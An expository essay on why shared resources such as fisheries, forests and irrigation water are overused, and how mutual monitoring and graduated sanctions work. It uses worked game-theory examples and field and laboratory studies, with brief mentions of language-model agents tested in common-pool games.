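# Mutual Monitoring and Sanctions Against Overuse of Shared Resources by Powerful Agents

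## Why shared resources are overused, and what makes a user powerful

Through mutual monitoring and sanctioning, the users of a shared resource protect it without a separate police force. They watch how much each user takes, or the effects of that use, and penalize anyone who takes too much. Groups of fishers, herders and irrigating farmers have long run their grounds, pastures and canals this way. The same problem can arise among AI agents, which may share computing capacity, emergency reserves or infrastructure with limits on use (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026, *Draining the Energy Commons*). The arrangement is harder to maintain when one user alone can take enough to ruin the resource, or can ignore whatever the others do in response.

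### The resource and its regrowth

A common-pool resource is one that many people can use, that is hard to keep users out of, and where what one user takes is no longer available to others. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared it with three other kinds of goods in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009). Food is also used up, but a seller can easily withhold it from people who do not pay. National defence is as hard to withhold as a fishing ground, but protecting one citizen leaves no less protection for others. A theatre can turn people away, and until it is full, an extra spectator takes nothing from the others. Fisheries, forests, groundwater basins and the atmosphere are difficult to manage because it is hard to keep users out and each use leaves less for others.

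A resource can be common-pool whether a government, a firm, a village or nobody owns it. When nobody owns it and anyone may take what they like, economists call it open access.

The stock is the amount of the resource present at a given time. Many stocks grow back, and the standard description of how they do so is the logistic curve:

growth = r × S × (1 − S/K)

Here S is the stock, K is the capacity (the largest stock the environment can support) and r is the growth rate of a very small stock. The stock adds little when it is small, because there are few animals to breed, or when it is near capacity, because of crowding. Growth peaks at half capacity. With K at 1,000 and r at 0.4, a stock of 500 adds 100 a year, while stocks of 100 and 900 each add 36.

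The sustainable take is the total amount users can remove each round without shrinking the stock. In this fishery, it is 100 at the peak and 36 near either end. Taking 100 every year is risky. If a bad winter cuts the stock to 450, growth drops to 99. If users still take 100, the stock shrinks, growth falls further, and the decline speeds up until no fish remain.

### Open access: Gordon and Hardin

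In 1951 the economist H. Scott Gordon surveyed the fisheries of Prince Edward Island in Canada and found that the number of traps and fishermen had grown substantially while landings had not risen in years. The pattern was clearest for lobster. Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2023), in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, trace how he turned this observation into theory. Gordon published the finished theory in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954), where he argued that what people call overexploitation is really a sign that the sea yields no economic rent, meaning no surplus over the cost of fishing.

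A fisherman will join a fishing ground if the average catch per boat covers the cost of running a boat. He does not count the fish that the other boats will lose as a result. Boats therefore keep arriving until the average catch only just covers costs, which leaves no surplus.

Gordon's equations show how large the waste can be. Let E be fishing effort, a the unfished stock, b how strongly catches thin the stock, c how easily boats catch fish and q the cost of a unit of effort. The catch is worth caE/(1 + cbE), and the effort costs qE. If the first boat on an untouched ground would earn four times its costs, then ca = 4q. Profit is greatest when cbE is 1, but under open access boats keep arriving until cbE reaches 3, where nobody makes a profit. Effort is then three times as high, but the catch is only one and a half times as large. At the lower level of effort, half of all revenue would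 have been surplus.

None of these equations includes time. Parent and colleagues show that the biologist Milner Schaefer added a model of fish populations rising and falling in 1957, though textbooks often credit it to Gordon. Gordon's argument explains why fishing grounds are crowded and fishermen are poor, but it does not by itself predict that the fish will run out.

"The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), the more famous account, does predict ruin. In it, the ecologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain from it but bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass, so each herder keeps adding animals. "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," Hardin concluded. Hardin worried chiefly about human population growth and proposed "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" as the remedy.

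Karpoff (2021) calls this account widely influential but conceptually flawed. Hardin traced the problem to free will in a world of limited capacity, which led to coercive policies such as command-and-control regulation. Gordon had blamed missing ownership, a diagnosis that eventually led to tradable individual fishing quotas. Hardin later conceded that the title should have been "The Tragedy of the Unregulated Commons". This substantially weakens his original claim, because it implies that a pasture with working rules avoids the tragedy. The remaining question is who makes and enforces those rules.

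### Ostrom's reply

Many readers of Hardin assumed that the rules had to come from government. Ostrom objected that this conclusion relied on an analogy. Analysts had likened resource users to the suspects in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. Investigators deliberately keep the suspects apart, whereas herders and fishers can talk to each other and sometimes change the rules they live under. Whether they succeed is an empirical question, and the answer varies from place to place.

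Ostrom's group screened more than 500 case studies and coded 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems in detail. Of the fishing groups, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how much they could harvest, and 11 had no organisation. The pessimists' predictions of overuse held up well where users did not know one another and could not communicate, and so could not build up agreements.

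Laboratory work fits the same pattern. Ostrom's *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems* (2010), the published version of the lecture, describes an experiment in which eight people divided tokens between a safe investment and a common pool. The group would have earned the most by putting 36 tokens into the pool. Game theory predicted that self-interested players would put in 64, and the participants put in even more. When they could talk face to face between rounds, their joint earnings rose sharply, although nobody could force anyone to keep a promise.

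Ostrom had hoped to find particular rules that successful communities shared. The rules turned out to vary too much, so she looked for broader regularities among systems that had lasted a long time and named them design principles. In the wording that Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás revised in 2009, they come to this:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
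2. The rules suit local conditions, and users bear costs in proportion to what they get.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Users, or monitors who answer to the users, watch both what people take and what condition the resource is in.
5. Sanctions start very low and become stronger if a user keeps breaking the rule.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.
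7. The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, governance has several layers.

The same three scholars reviewed more than 100 studies that had tested the principles, and two-thirds supported them. That is respectable support, but it only shows which features go together with survival and cannot show that any single one produced it. Monitoring and graduated sanctions (penalties that start small and rise with repetition or seriousness) deserve the most attention here because they act directly on a user who is tempted to take more. The other principles mostly determine whether people accept the rules and whether monitoring and sanctions can last.

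### A pool of 120

A small example lets us calculate how strong the temptation is. Its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and don't describe a real fishery.

A pool holds 120 units. Each round, the users take what they want, and whatever they leave doubles, up to a maximum of 120. The pool grows most when they leave 60, half of its capacity, as on the logistic curve. The most they can sustainably take each round is therefore 60, or 15 each for four users. Borah (2026) used this pool in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* to test language-model agents, which are large language models that repeatedly receive a description of a situation and choose an action. Borah's agents were also rewarded for whatever stayed in the pool, but this example counts only what users take.

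Now suppose one user takes 30. The excess take, the amount beyond the user's share of the sustainable take, is 15. The group has removed 75 and left 45, which grows back to 90. To bring the pool back to 120, the users must again leave 60, so they can take only 30 in total next round instead of the usual 60. If they share this reduction of 30 equally, each gives up 7.5.

The overuser has gained 15 and lost 7.5, for a net gain of 7.5. The other three have lost 22.5 between them, so the group is 15 worse off.

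Much depends on what the group does after the excess:

| What the users do | Round 1 stock | Round 2 stock | Round 3 stock | Round 4 stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone always takes 15 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| One takes 30 once, then the group takes 30 in total for one round | 120 | 90 | 120 | 120 |
| One takes 30 once, then the group takes half the stock every round | 120 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
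| One takes 30 once, then everyone goes back to 15 | 120 | 90 | 60 | 0 |

If the group repairs the pool promptly, it loses 30 once. If it settles for a pool of 90, it loses 15 in every later round. If it carries on as if nothing had happened, the pool is empty within three rounds of taking, even though only one person broke the rule and only once.

The general form follows in a few steps. Let a user take x units too many. The group leaves x fewer units, the next stock is 2x smaller, and the group must forgo 2x to repair it. Let s be the share of that later loss which the overuser bears, and d the weight the overuser gives to the next round compared with this one, where 1 means equal weight and 0 means complete indifference. The overuser gains x now and loses 2x × s × d later, so that

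net gain per unit of excess = 1 − 2sd

Overuse pays whenever s × d is below one half. With four equal users who value the next round as much as this one, s is 1/4 and d is 1, and each excess unit brings a net gain of one half. Two equal users gain from overuse if they value the next round any less than this one, and otherwise break even. A sole owner has an s of 1 and gains only if the next round counts for less than half as much as this one. As the number of users grows, s shrinks and the net gain from each excess unit approaches the unit's full value.

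The 2 in the formula is there because the stock doubles each round. If the stock grew only 5 percent a round, the 2 would become 1.05, and even a sole owner would gain by taking too much whenever d fell below about 0.95. This makes slow-growing resources harder to protect, however many people use them.

The formula covers a single act of overuse, followed by prompt repair and no retaliation, so it should not be read as a forecast of collapse. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues review theoretical work on fisheries over time in which self-interested users earn less than they could by cooperating, but deplete the stock only if they give too little weight to the future.

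### What makes a user powerful

The four users have been alike so far. A dominant user is one who can take more than the others, acts after seeing what they do, controls what they know, or is hard for them to punish. These advantages often occur together, but they cause different kinds of harm.

The best-known way of studying powerful users comes from *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011), which gave groups of four people a pool worth $120. In the basic game, all four decided at the same time how much to take, up to $30 each. In a second version, a "boss" chose last, after seeing the other three decisions, with the same $30 limit. In a third, a "king" chose last and could take everything that was left. Groups earned less on average with a boss than in the basic game, and least with a king. Borah applied the design to language-model agents and added a version in which the king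 also tells the others how large the pool is.

The plainest kind of power is the capacity to take more. In the illustration, three users who take 15 each leave 75 in the pool. A user with no limit can take all 75 and destroy the resource, or take 15 a round indefinitely, which is worth 15/(1 − d) to someone who values each round at d times the one before. The two options are equal when d is 0.8. An unlimited user whose d is lower does better by destroying the pool, and in a final round even the most patient one gains by emptying it.

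Moving last is an advantage even without extra capacity. Suppose three users hold back and take 10 units each. The last mover sees 90 units remaining and takes 30. The 60 units left double to 120, so the pool looks healthy, but the last mover has gained from the other three users' restraint. They cannot respond until the next round, and if they watch only the stock, they will not notice that the last mover took more than they did.

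A king who controls information about the pool can induce that restraint in the others. Suppose the king knows the pool holds 120 but announces that it holds 80. Based on the announced figure, the sustainable take is 40, and an honest user's share is 10. The other three users take 10 each, the king takes 30, and the stock recovers completely. Borah notes that a king could also exaggerate the size of the pool, which may lead the others to take more and hasten the collapse.

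Neither set of games includes penalties, so neither covers immunity to them. Outside the laboratory, users can be immune because they are wealthy enough that a fine is trivial, because they can retaliate, or because of their position. Downstream farmers, for example, cannot deprive an upstream farmer of water in return. Immunity also changes s, because a user whom nobody can compel may refuse to share in the repair. In that case s is 0, so the overuser keeps the full 15 and the other three bear the full loss of 30.

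Power over the rules does further harm. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on Ostrom's award observes that people are more likely to break rules dictated by powerful insiders. When a dominant user sets the quota, other users may therefore overuse the resource more, adding to the dominant user's own overuse.

### The public goods game

Much of the evidence on punishment comes from the public goods game, which involves no natural resource. Players choose how much to pay into a pot that the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. In the version by Cox and colleagues, four players start with $10 each and the experimenter triples the pot. Each dollar paid in returns 75 cents to every player, so it costs the payer 25 cents and earns the group $2. Each player ends with $30 if everyone pays in everything and $10 if nobody pays. A player who pays nothing while the other three pay everything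 ends with $32.50 and leaves them with $22.50 each. To study peer punishment, researchers add a second stage in which players see what the others paid and can spend their own money to reduce someone else's earnings. Cox and colleagues designed their $120 pool as the exact counterpart of this game: money left in the pool pays out just as money paid into the pot does, so a purely self-interested player faces the same choice in both. Findings on punishment should therefore carry over to shared resources to a fair extent. However, the pot does not regrow between rounds, so players cannot permanently ruin it, and Cox and colleagues found that kings took far more from a common pool than from a pot that others had filled.

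### Observe, attribute, penalise

To restrain an overuser, the other users have to notice that someone has taken too much, then correctly identify who did, and then penalise that person enough to remove the gain.

Users may start by checking the stock. If they expect 120 and find 90, they know that something has gone wrong, but not that anyone overused the pool. A bad season could also produce 90, if users had left the proper 60 and it had grown by half instead of doubling. And if the last user to harvest takes what the others refrained from taking, the stock will still be 120, so the excess shows up only in individual takings.

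A group needs more detailed information than the total take to identify who overused the resource. A total of 75 could come from one user taking 30 and three taking 15 each, or from four users taking 18.75 each. If the group penalises the wrong member, it discourages someone who kept the rule and leaves the overuser's profit untouched.

The penalty then has to outweigh the gain. In the illustration, a guaranteed loss of more than 7.5 is enough to deter an overuser who shares in the repair, but one who refuses to share must lose more than 15. Someone must be willing to impose that loss and able to enforce it. Timing also matters when the overuser has no limit on what it can take. Exclusion is a severe penalty while the pool is full, but a user who has just taken the last 75 units loses nothing by being excluded.

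## What users can see of one another's takings

A villager who comes upon a neighbour felling a tree in the shared forest sees the taking itself. If the villager finds only a fresh stump beside the neighbour's plot the next morning, he sees one user's effect on the stock. A survey showing that the forest has thinned reveals only the total effect, to which every user, and perhaps a drought, may have contributed.

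Catching someone in the act identifies the culprit, but a witness has to be there at the right moment. The effects of taking can be checked later, but they identify who was responsible only if the resource stays in place, as trees do. Fish swim away, and a well lowers the water under the neighbours' land as well as its owner's. Atmospheric measurements can show that somebody is releasing a banned gas before anyone knows where the factory is.

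When users can't watch one another take a resource, they can sometimes rely on indirect evidence. For example, the electricity meter on a well pump indicates how much water was pumped, although an old pump uses more power for the same amount of water.

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) objected that much of the theory of repeated cooperation assumes every user already knows what all the others did in the last round. In the communities she studied, people spent time and effort to find this out.

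### When only the total is visible

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, worked out what a group can achieve if it sees only a total. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, describes the problem as how to pay team members who can observe their joint output but not one another's effort. Rasmusen (1987) summarizes the resulting theorem as saying that no contract that divides all the output among the members can induce them to work as hard as would be best for the team.

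Suppose one member of a team of four slacks and output falls by 1. That member will weigh the loss properly only if their own pay falls by the full 1. Since nobody knows who slacked, everyone's pay must fall by 1, for a total of 4. Output has fallen by only 1, so the team would have to give up the other 3.

In symbols, let x be output and sᵢ(x) the pay of member i. Efficient effort requires each member's pay to move one for one with output, while full sharing requires the changes in pay to add up to the change in output:

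sᵢ′(x) = 1 for every member i

s₁′(x) + s₂′(x) + … + sₙ′(x) = 1

Both can hold only when n is 1, that is, when there is no team.

The same difficulty arises with the pool of 120. If the stock turns out to be 90, fining each of the four users 8 units would remove an overuser's net gain of 7.5, whoever the overuser is. The fines would also raise 32 units, which the group cannot return in equal shares, because each user would get back exactly what it had paid.

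Fining one user at random and dividing the fine among the other three does no better. With a fine of F, the culprit has a one-in-four chance of paying F and a three-in-four chance of receiving a third of F, which averages out to zero however large F is. The lottery deters only people who mind the chance of losing F more than they value the larger chance of gaining a third of F. Rasmusen opens with a passage from Mark Twain, who thought French railways had so few accidents because someone had to suffer for each one.

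Holmstrom's remedy is to have an outsider run a scheme that does not balance the group's budget. Each of the four users could deposit 8 units with the outsider and forfeit them whenever the stock falls short. But the outsider would then profit from a shortage. An overuser would gain 7.5 units and forfeit 8, so a secret payment from the outsider of anything above 0.5 would make overuse worthwhile, and the outsider would collect 32. The users would also lose their deposits if a bad winter reduced the stock, even if all four had been honest.

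Better information about individuals avoids much of this. Holmstrom also analysed the value of judging people against one another. Bad weather reduces every boat's catch, so a group that sees individual catches can allow for the weather by comparing them. If one boat lands its usual catch while every other boat's has halved, the group at least has reason to ask its crew for an explanation.

### Punishing everyone after a bad signal

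A group without an outsider or individual records can still threaten to stop holding back. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed how this might work in a cartel, a group of firms that agree to limit output to keep the price high. The firms see the market price but not one another's output. A low price may mean someone has cheated, or just that customers are buying less.

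The firms therefore settle on a trigger price. As long as the price stays above it, they all limit their output. When it drops below, they all compete freely for a set number of periods and then return to the agreement. If they have chosen the trigger and the length of the price war well, nobody cheats. Every price war then follows from a chance fall in demand. The firms know this, but they have to go through with the price war anyway, because cheating would become profitable if they ignored low prices.

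The same calculation for a shared pool shows what honest users lose. Suppose each user earns 15 in a round when everyone shows restraint and 5 in a round when the agreement is suspended and everyone takes as much as they can. Even with restraint, the stock has a one in ten chance of falling short after each round. If somebody overuses the pool, that chance rises to six in ten, and the overuser gains 7.5. Users value later rounds as much as the present one.

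If each shortfall suspends the agreement for T rounds, honest users get ten rounds of restraint on average, followed by T rounds of scrambling:

average earnings per round, v = (10 × 15 + T × 5) / (10 + T)

loss from setting off a suspension = T × (v − 5)

With a one-round suspension, v is 14.1 and the loss is 9.1. Overuse raises the probability of that loss by 0.5, so the expected loss from overuse is about 4.5, which is too little to outweigh a gain of 7.5. With a two-round suspension, v is 13.3 and the loss is 16.7, so the expected loss rises to 8.3, which is enough to outweigh the gain. But each user then averages 13.3 instead of 15, a ninth less, even though nobody breaks the rule.

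The arrangement reduces earnings much more when the signal is vaguer. If overuse raises the chance of a shortfall only from 10 to 30 percent, the suspension has to last seven rounds, and average earnings fall to 10.9. If overuse raises the chance by less than 7.5 percentage points, no suspension is long enough to deter it.

These calculations overstate how well the method works when the shared resource is a living one. A cartel can raise its price again as soon as a price war ends, but a fish stock needs time to regrow after a period of unrestrained fishing, and a badly depleted stock may not recover. A fishing village would do better to suspend something else its members value, such as loans of gear or help with repairs.

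People may also find it hard to return to cooperation after it breaks down. In the laboratory experiments of *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, monitoring was a key factor in players' collusion, but permanent price wars described their behaviour better than temporary ones. If the pool's users behaved that way, an agreement among four perfectly honest people would last ten rounds on average and then end permanently.

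Ostrom describes how, in the Japanese village of Yamanaka during the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone broke the rules of the common forest. People crept in at night, cut trees above the permitted size and used forbidden tools. Inspectors who saw them kept quiet out of sympathy. The offenders took only what they desperately needed, and the forest survived. The villagers could be lenient because they knew who was taking wood and why. If they had known only that the forest was shrinking, they could not have told whether people were taking wood out of hardship or greed.

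### The inspection game

Now the group can check individuals. A user decides whether to take the extra 15 units, for a net gain of 7.5, and a monitor decides whether to inspect. Inspecting costs the monitor 1. The monitor gains 5 from catching an overuser, who then pays a fine of 30.

| | Monitor inspects | Monitor does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| User takes too much | User −22.5, monitor +4 | User +7.5, monitor 0 |
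| User keeps the rule | User 0, monitor −1 | User 0, monitor 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the monitor always inspects, the user keeps the rule, and the monitor loses 1 by inspecting needlessly. If the monitor stops, the user starts taking too much, and inspecting becomes worthwhile again. In the only stable outcome, both choose unpredictably, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by switching.

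Let p be the chance that the monitor inspects and q the chance that the user takes too much. In this equilibrium, the user is indifferent when 7.5 − 30p = 0, so p is one quarter. The monitor is indifferent when 5q − 1 = 0, so q is one fifth.

Doubling the fine does not change how often overuse happens:

| Situation | Inspection rate | Overuse rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Fine of 60 instead of 30 | 1/8 | 1/5 |
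| Overuser refuses to share the repair and gains 15 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| A catch is worth 10 to the monitor | 1/4 | 1/10 |
| Inspecting costs 0.25 | 1/4 | 1/20 |

A larger fine deters users at first. The monitor then finds fewer offenders and inspects less, so users return to overuse until it is again just common enough to make inspection worthwhile. The fine and the overuser's gain determine how often the monitor inspects, while the monitor's cost and reward for inspecting determine how much overuse remains.

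Fines can still be useful, because the result depends on the monitor deciding afresh each time whether to inspect. If a group can commit to a patrol roster that inspects slightly more often than one round in four, it will completely deter a purely self-interested user. With a fine of 60, one round in eight is enough, so the larger fine halves the patrolling needed. Keeping to the roster is hard, because a patrol that works catches nobody, and its members will eventually question whether it is worth the effort.

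A group can also tie the monitor's reward to the fine. Guards in the Spanish *huertas*, old irrigation communities in eastern Spain, keep part of the fines, and Ostrom reports that the detectives who guarded Japanese village commons kept the sake they collected from offenders. If the guard's reward of 5 for a catch is a one-sixth share of a 30-unit fine, doubling the fine raises the reward to 10 and cuts overuse from a fifth to a tenth. This arrangement also gives guards a reason to accuse innocent people and no reason to want offenses to stop.

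Breen and Tavoni's *Guards vs Vigilantes* compares guards paid from a tax with users who punish one another, using a model in which strategies spread when they earn more. Guards could prevent all overuse under a wider range of conditions than users could. But the model with guards also had a stable state in which everyone overused the resource and paid the penalty.

The simple game leaves out a reward that Ostrom thought earlier writers had missed. Most people in these communities are willing to hold back as long as most others do. They therefore need to know whether others are holding back, so a monitor who finds no offender still learns something useful. If that reassurance is worth 0.8 to the monitor, it offsets all but 0.2 of the burden of inspecting, and overuse falls from 20 percent to 4 percent. If it is worth more than 1, the monitor always inspects and overuse disappears.

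### Irrigators who guard one another

Farmers who share a canal can reduce the effort of watching one another almost to nothing. Franz Weissing and Elinor Ostrom modelled them in *Irrigation Institutions and the Games Irrigators Play* (1991). The farmers take turns drawing water. The one whose turn it is chooses whether to take the permitted amount or steal more, and those waiting choose whether to watch. There is no separate guard, so the likely victims of a theft have to detect it themselves. As in the inspection game, if watching takes any effort and benefits the watchers only when they catch a thief, they will not watch constantly unless there is something to catch, so some stealing persists.

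How much overuse persists depends on the rules for sharing water. Ostrom explains that under a rotation, the farmer whose turn is ending would like to run over, and the next farmer, waiting nearby, would like to start early. Each stops the other, and neither makes a special trip because both have come to the gate for their own water. If watching lowers the next farmer's payoff by 0.05 instead of 1, and stopping a theft still raises it by 5, the equilibrium rate of overuse falls from 20% to 1%.

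Rotation also makes it easier for farmers to spot violations. A neighbour who sees a gate open during someone else's turn knows that a rule has been broken, but would learn little from an open gate if everyone could irrigate at any time. Fishers at Alanya in Turkey get the same benefit by rotating fishing sites. A boat in the wrong place is easy to recognise, and the fisher whose turn it is to use the site has the strongest reason to object and will find the boat there on arrival.

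Trawick's *Successfully governing the commons* describes a Peruvian village where fair shares and open procedures give irrigators a strong incentive to obey the rules. Elsewhere in the study, landowners' relative status determines the watering order, or a state official sets it according to each crop's needs. A farmer there would find it harder to tell by watching whether someone is taking water out of turn.

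Work can be made visible in much the same way. In the northern Philippines, a federation of nine irrigation societies, or *zanjeras*, rebuilds a 100-metre brush dam whenever the river destroys it, sometimes three or four times a year. The members divide the dam into seven sections, one for each work team, so every team can see how far the others have got. In 1980 the average working member owed about 39 days of labour and missed about two. Ostrom, drawing on Robert Siy's fieldwork, puts attendance at about 94 percent.

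Users can watch one another this easily only when they are close together. In very dry periods, the upstream societies let the whole flow pass to those downstream for several nights in a row. The downstream farmers then have to send teams up the canal to close the outlets and guard them. In the Japanese village of Shiwa, a severe drought made the temptation to break the dikes so strong that even the guards could not be trusted, so all the adult men patrolled together every night until the emergency passed.

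### Forests and wells

The models predict less overuse where monitoring takes little effort or benefits the people who do it. Field studies have mostly tested the simpler claim that places with more monitoring have healthier resources.

In *Local Enforcement and Better Forests* (2005), Clark Gibson, John Williams and Elinor Ostrom studied 178 groups of forest users. Groups that regularly monitored and enforced their rules tended to have forests in better condition. The association remained after the researchers controlled for how much members trusted and helped one another, how much they depended on the forest and whether they had a formal organisation. In *The Mode of Communication as a Driver of Sustainable … Resource Use* (2023), Herne, Kuyper and Lappalainen cite the study to support the claim that mutual monitoring matters especially where trust is low.

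Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld studied 49 forest groups in Ethiopia for *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (2010). They used an experiment to identify conditional cooperators, people who contribute to a common pot if others do, and a survey to measure how much time members spent monitoring. They compared both with the state of the groups' forests. Groups with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests, and monitoring was one of the main ways conditional cooperators enforced cooperation. This fits Ostrom's account of why users monitor one another.

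Neither study can rule out that the causation runs partly the other way. People have more reason to guard a valuable forest, and a group that can organise patrols is probably good at organising other things too.

Random assignment deals with that problem. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) reports on coordinated trials in six countries. The researchers introduced monitoring in 400 communities chosen at random and collected data in 347 others for comparison.

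| Country | Resource | Measure of use or damage | Communities with monitoring | Communities without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Electricity used by wells | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water | Pollutants in the water | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Electricity used by wells, water quality | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Deforestation | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Deforestation | 39 | 37 |
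| Uganda | Forest | Deforestation, forest quality | 60 | 50 |

The programmes lasted 12 to 15 months. Partner organisations trained and paid local monitors, who reported on the resource monthly or quarterly. Other residents heard the results at meetings or read them on leaflets and posters. In five countries, at least 80 percent of the communities kept monitoring in every quarter.

Taken together, the trials showed that monitoring modestly reduced use of the resource and made users modestly more satisfied and better informed. According to Purohit's policy brief, the effect was largest where overuse had been worst. Monitoring did not consistently change people's sense of responsibility for the resource, which rose in Liberia and fell in Peru. In Peru, the main threat came from outsiders, whom the residents' norms could hardly restrain.

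A modest effect is unsurprising, because the programmes mainly made the condition of the resource visible and did not add a new system of penalties. A villager who learns that the water table is falling may still not know whose pump is responsible. The trials are therefore better evidence of the value of knowing the resource's overall condition than of what happens when users can see and penalise each other's takings.

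Brazil was the exception on take-up, and monitoring there dwindled over the year. Partner organisations had less local presence, and the water-level sensors did not work in every community. A follow-up, *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil*, found that communities were less likely to take part if their leaders, or residents in general, had difficulty coordinating with one another. Physical obstacles also reduced uptake. Mutual monitoring is hard with groundwater because users cannot see even the total without an instrument.

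The leader of a group may be the one overusing its resource. *Internal versus top-down monitoring in community resource management* (Kahsay and Bulte, 2021) reports a randomised trial among forest groups in Ethiopia's Oromia region. Each group had at most 30 members and exclusive rights to its block of forest. The leaders tended to be richer and better educated than other members, and many were religious or clan leaders. On preparatory visits, the researchers found evidence that some leaders were working with brokers to sell forest products illegally.

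The trial compared three ways of holding leaders to account. In one set of groups, government officials monitored the leaders and could punish poor performance. In another, officials monitored the leaders and rewarded the best. In a third, members did the monitoring and received help that made it easier to replace a bad leader. Official monitoring with punishment raised members' income and consumption and reduced inequality. On average, neither official monitoring with rewards nor monitoring by members had an effect.

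This seems to contradict Ostrom, but monitoring by members did improve incomes in groups that relied heavily on the forest, where people already put a lot of effort into watching. Official monitoring worked best where members depended on the forest less. Kahsay and Bulte caution that these comparisons between groups are observational, and that the trial may have been too small to detect some real effects. The trial also measured livelihoods, not the state of the forest. Even so, the pattern fits the inspection game, in which people watch when they gain something from catching an overuser. A group with little at stake may need somebody else to do the watching.

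Publishing everyone's takings may not be the best form of disclosure. *Contrasting effects of information sharing on common-pool resource extraction behavior* (Dubois, Farolfi and colleagues, 2020) compared compulsory disclosure with two voluntary schemes in a laboratory experiment on a common pool. A voluntary scheme could lead to lower average extraction than the compulsory one. One possible reason is that a full list also shows honest users exactly how much others are taking without being punished.

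### Tracking boats from space

Fishers are harder to watch than irrigators, because boats work far apart, often at night, while on a canal the next user is waiting at the gate. Electronic tracking can make up for some of that distance. Many vessels carry an AIS transponder, which broadcasts identity, position and speed to prevent collisions. Satellites pick up the signals, and a vessel's track often shows whether it is fishing or just passing through.

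A captain can switch off a ship's AIS transponder. Satellite radar still detects the hull but does not identify the ship. In *Satellite Mapping Reveals Extensive Industrial Activity at Sea* (2024), Fernando Paolo and colleagues matched radar images from 2017 to 2021 against AIS signals and found that between 72 and 76 percent of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking. An observer knows that somebody was fishing in a certain place but not who, so the attribution problem returns in a milder form.

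Tracking works best with rules about place, because where all industrial fishing is illegal, a fishing boat inside the boundary is breaking the rule whatever it has in its nets. Jennifer Raynor and colleagues combined the two kinds of satellite data and reported their result in the title of their paper, *Little-to-No Industrial Fishing Occurs in Fully and Highly Protected Marine Areas* (2025). The low level of fishing may be partly due to where governments put these areas, since waters that few boats want are easier to close.

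A catch quota is harder to check from vessel tracks, which show where a boat went and for how long but not how much it caught. Inspectors still need to weigh the fish at the dock or put cameras on deck.

Local groups on land are taking up similar tools. *Community-Based Monitoring (CBM) in Practice* (Argyriou, Brofeldt and Theilade, 2026) examines digital monitoring by communities in five countries. Users often control whether the devices that monitor them are running. A group can respond by making a silent transponder or a missing report an offence. The others then have to prove only that a boat stopped transmitting, not what it caught during that time, although they need to make some allowance for genuine equipment failures.

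## How large a penalty must be, and what form it takes

A user who might get away with overuse has to weigh the gain against the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. Let G be the net gain from overuse, F the penalty and p the chance that the group imposes it. A user who cares only about average earnings keeps the rule when

p × F > G

In the pool of 120, someone who takes 30 instead of 15 and then shares in the repair gains 7.5. If the group catches and fines one overuser in four, the fine has to exceed 30, which equals two rounds of honest earnings.

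| Chance of a penalty | Fine must exceed, if the overuser shares in the repair | Fine must exceed, if the overuser refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 7.5 | 15 |
| 1 in 2 | 15 | 30 |
| 1 in 4 | 30 | 60 |
| 1 in 16 | 120 | 240 |

The last row is plausible. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis used a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection in an experiment with Colombian villagers, and Ostrom considers that rate realistic for rural areas in developing countries. In the pool of 120, a fine that deters at this rate would have to exceed the whole pool. In the experiment, villagers in five communities faced a new limit on their time in the forest, with a private penalty for anyone an inspector caught breaking it. They took more than villagers in five other communities who had no rule but could talk to one another.

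A flat fine also fails to deter someone who can take a lot. Suppose the fine is 31 for any excess and one overuser in four pays it, so the average fine is 7.75. This deters a user who can take at most 30, but not one who can take 45, because that user gains 15 after contributing to the repair and still faces an average fine of only 7.75. To deter both, the fine must increase by more than 2 units for each excess unit taken.

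Mistaken accusations raise the minimum fine further. If the group also fines honest users one round in twenty, deterrence depends on the difference between a rule-breaker's chance of being fined and an honest user's. The fine must then exceed 7.5 / (0.25 − 0.05), or 37.5, and each honest user loses nearly 2 units a round on average to undeserved fines.

Groups can't make up for poor monitoring simply by raising the fine, because many users could not pay it and a heavy penalty may cause resentment. Beckenkamp and Ostmann reported in 1999 that moderate sanctions reduced overuse in a laboratory commons, while higher ones could increase it because participants thought them unfair.

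### Answering overuse with overuse

Users who cannot fine anyone can still threaten to take more themselves. But if all four take 30, they empty the pool in one round. Each then earns what two rounds of restraint would have brought, and can earn nothing more.

As a threat, this can work on paper. Everyone takes 15 until somebody takes more, and from then on everyone takes as much as possible for ever, a strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger. After one user takes 30, the pool recovers only to 90. The four then scramble for it, get 22.5 each and leave nothing. With d again standing for the weight a user gives to the next round, restraint is the better choice when

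15/(1 − d) > 30 + 22.5d

which holds when d is above two-thirds.

If someone takes 30 anyway, the users could repair the pool by taking 7.5 each for one round and then going back to 15. Anyone with a d above one half prefers this to taking a last 22.5, including everyone patient enough to have been deterred by the threat. All four would therefore be better off forgiving the overuser, who may expect them to do so. But if they don't forgive, a single mistake destroys the pool.

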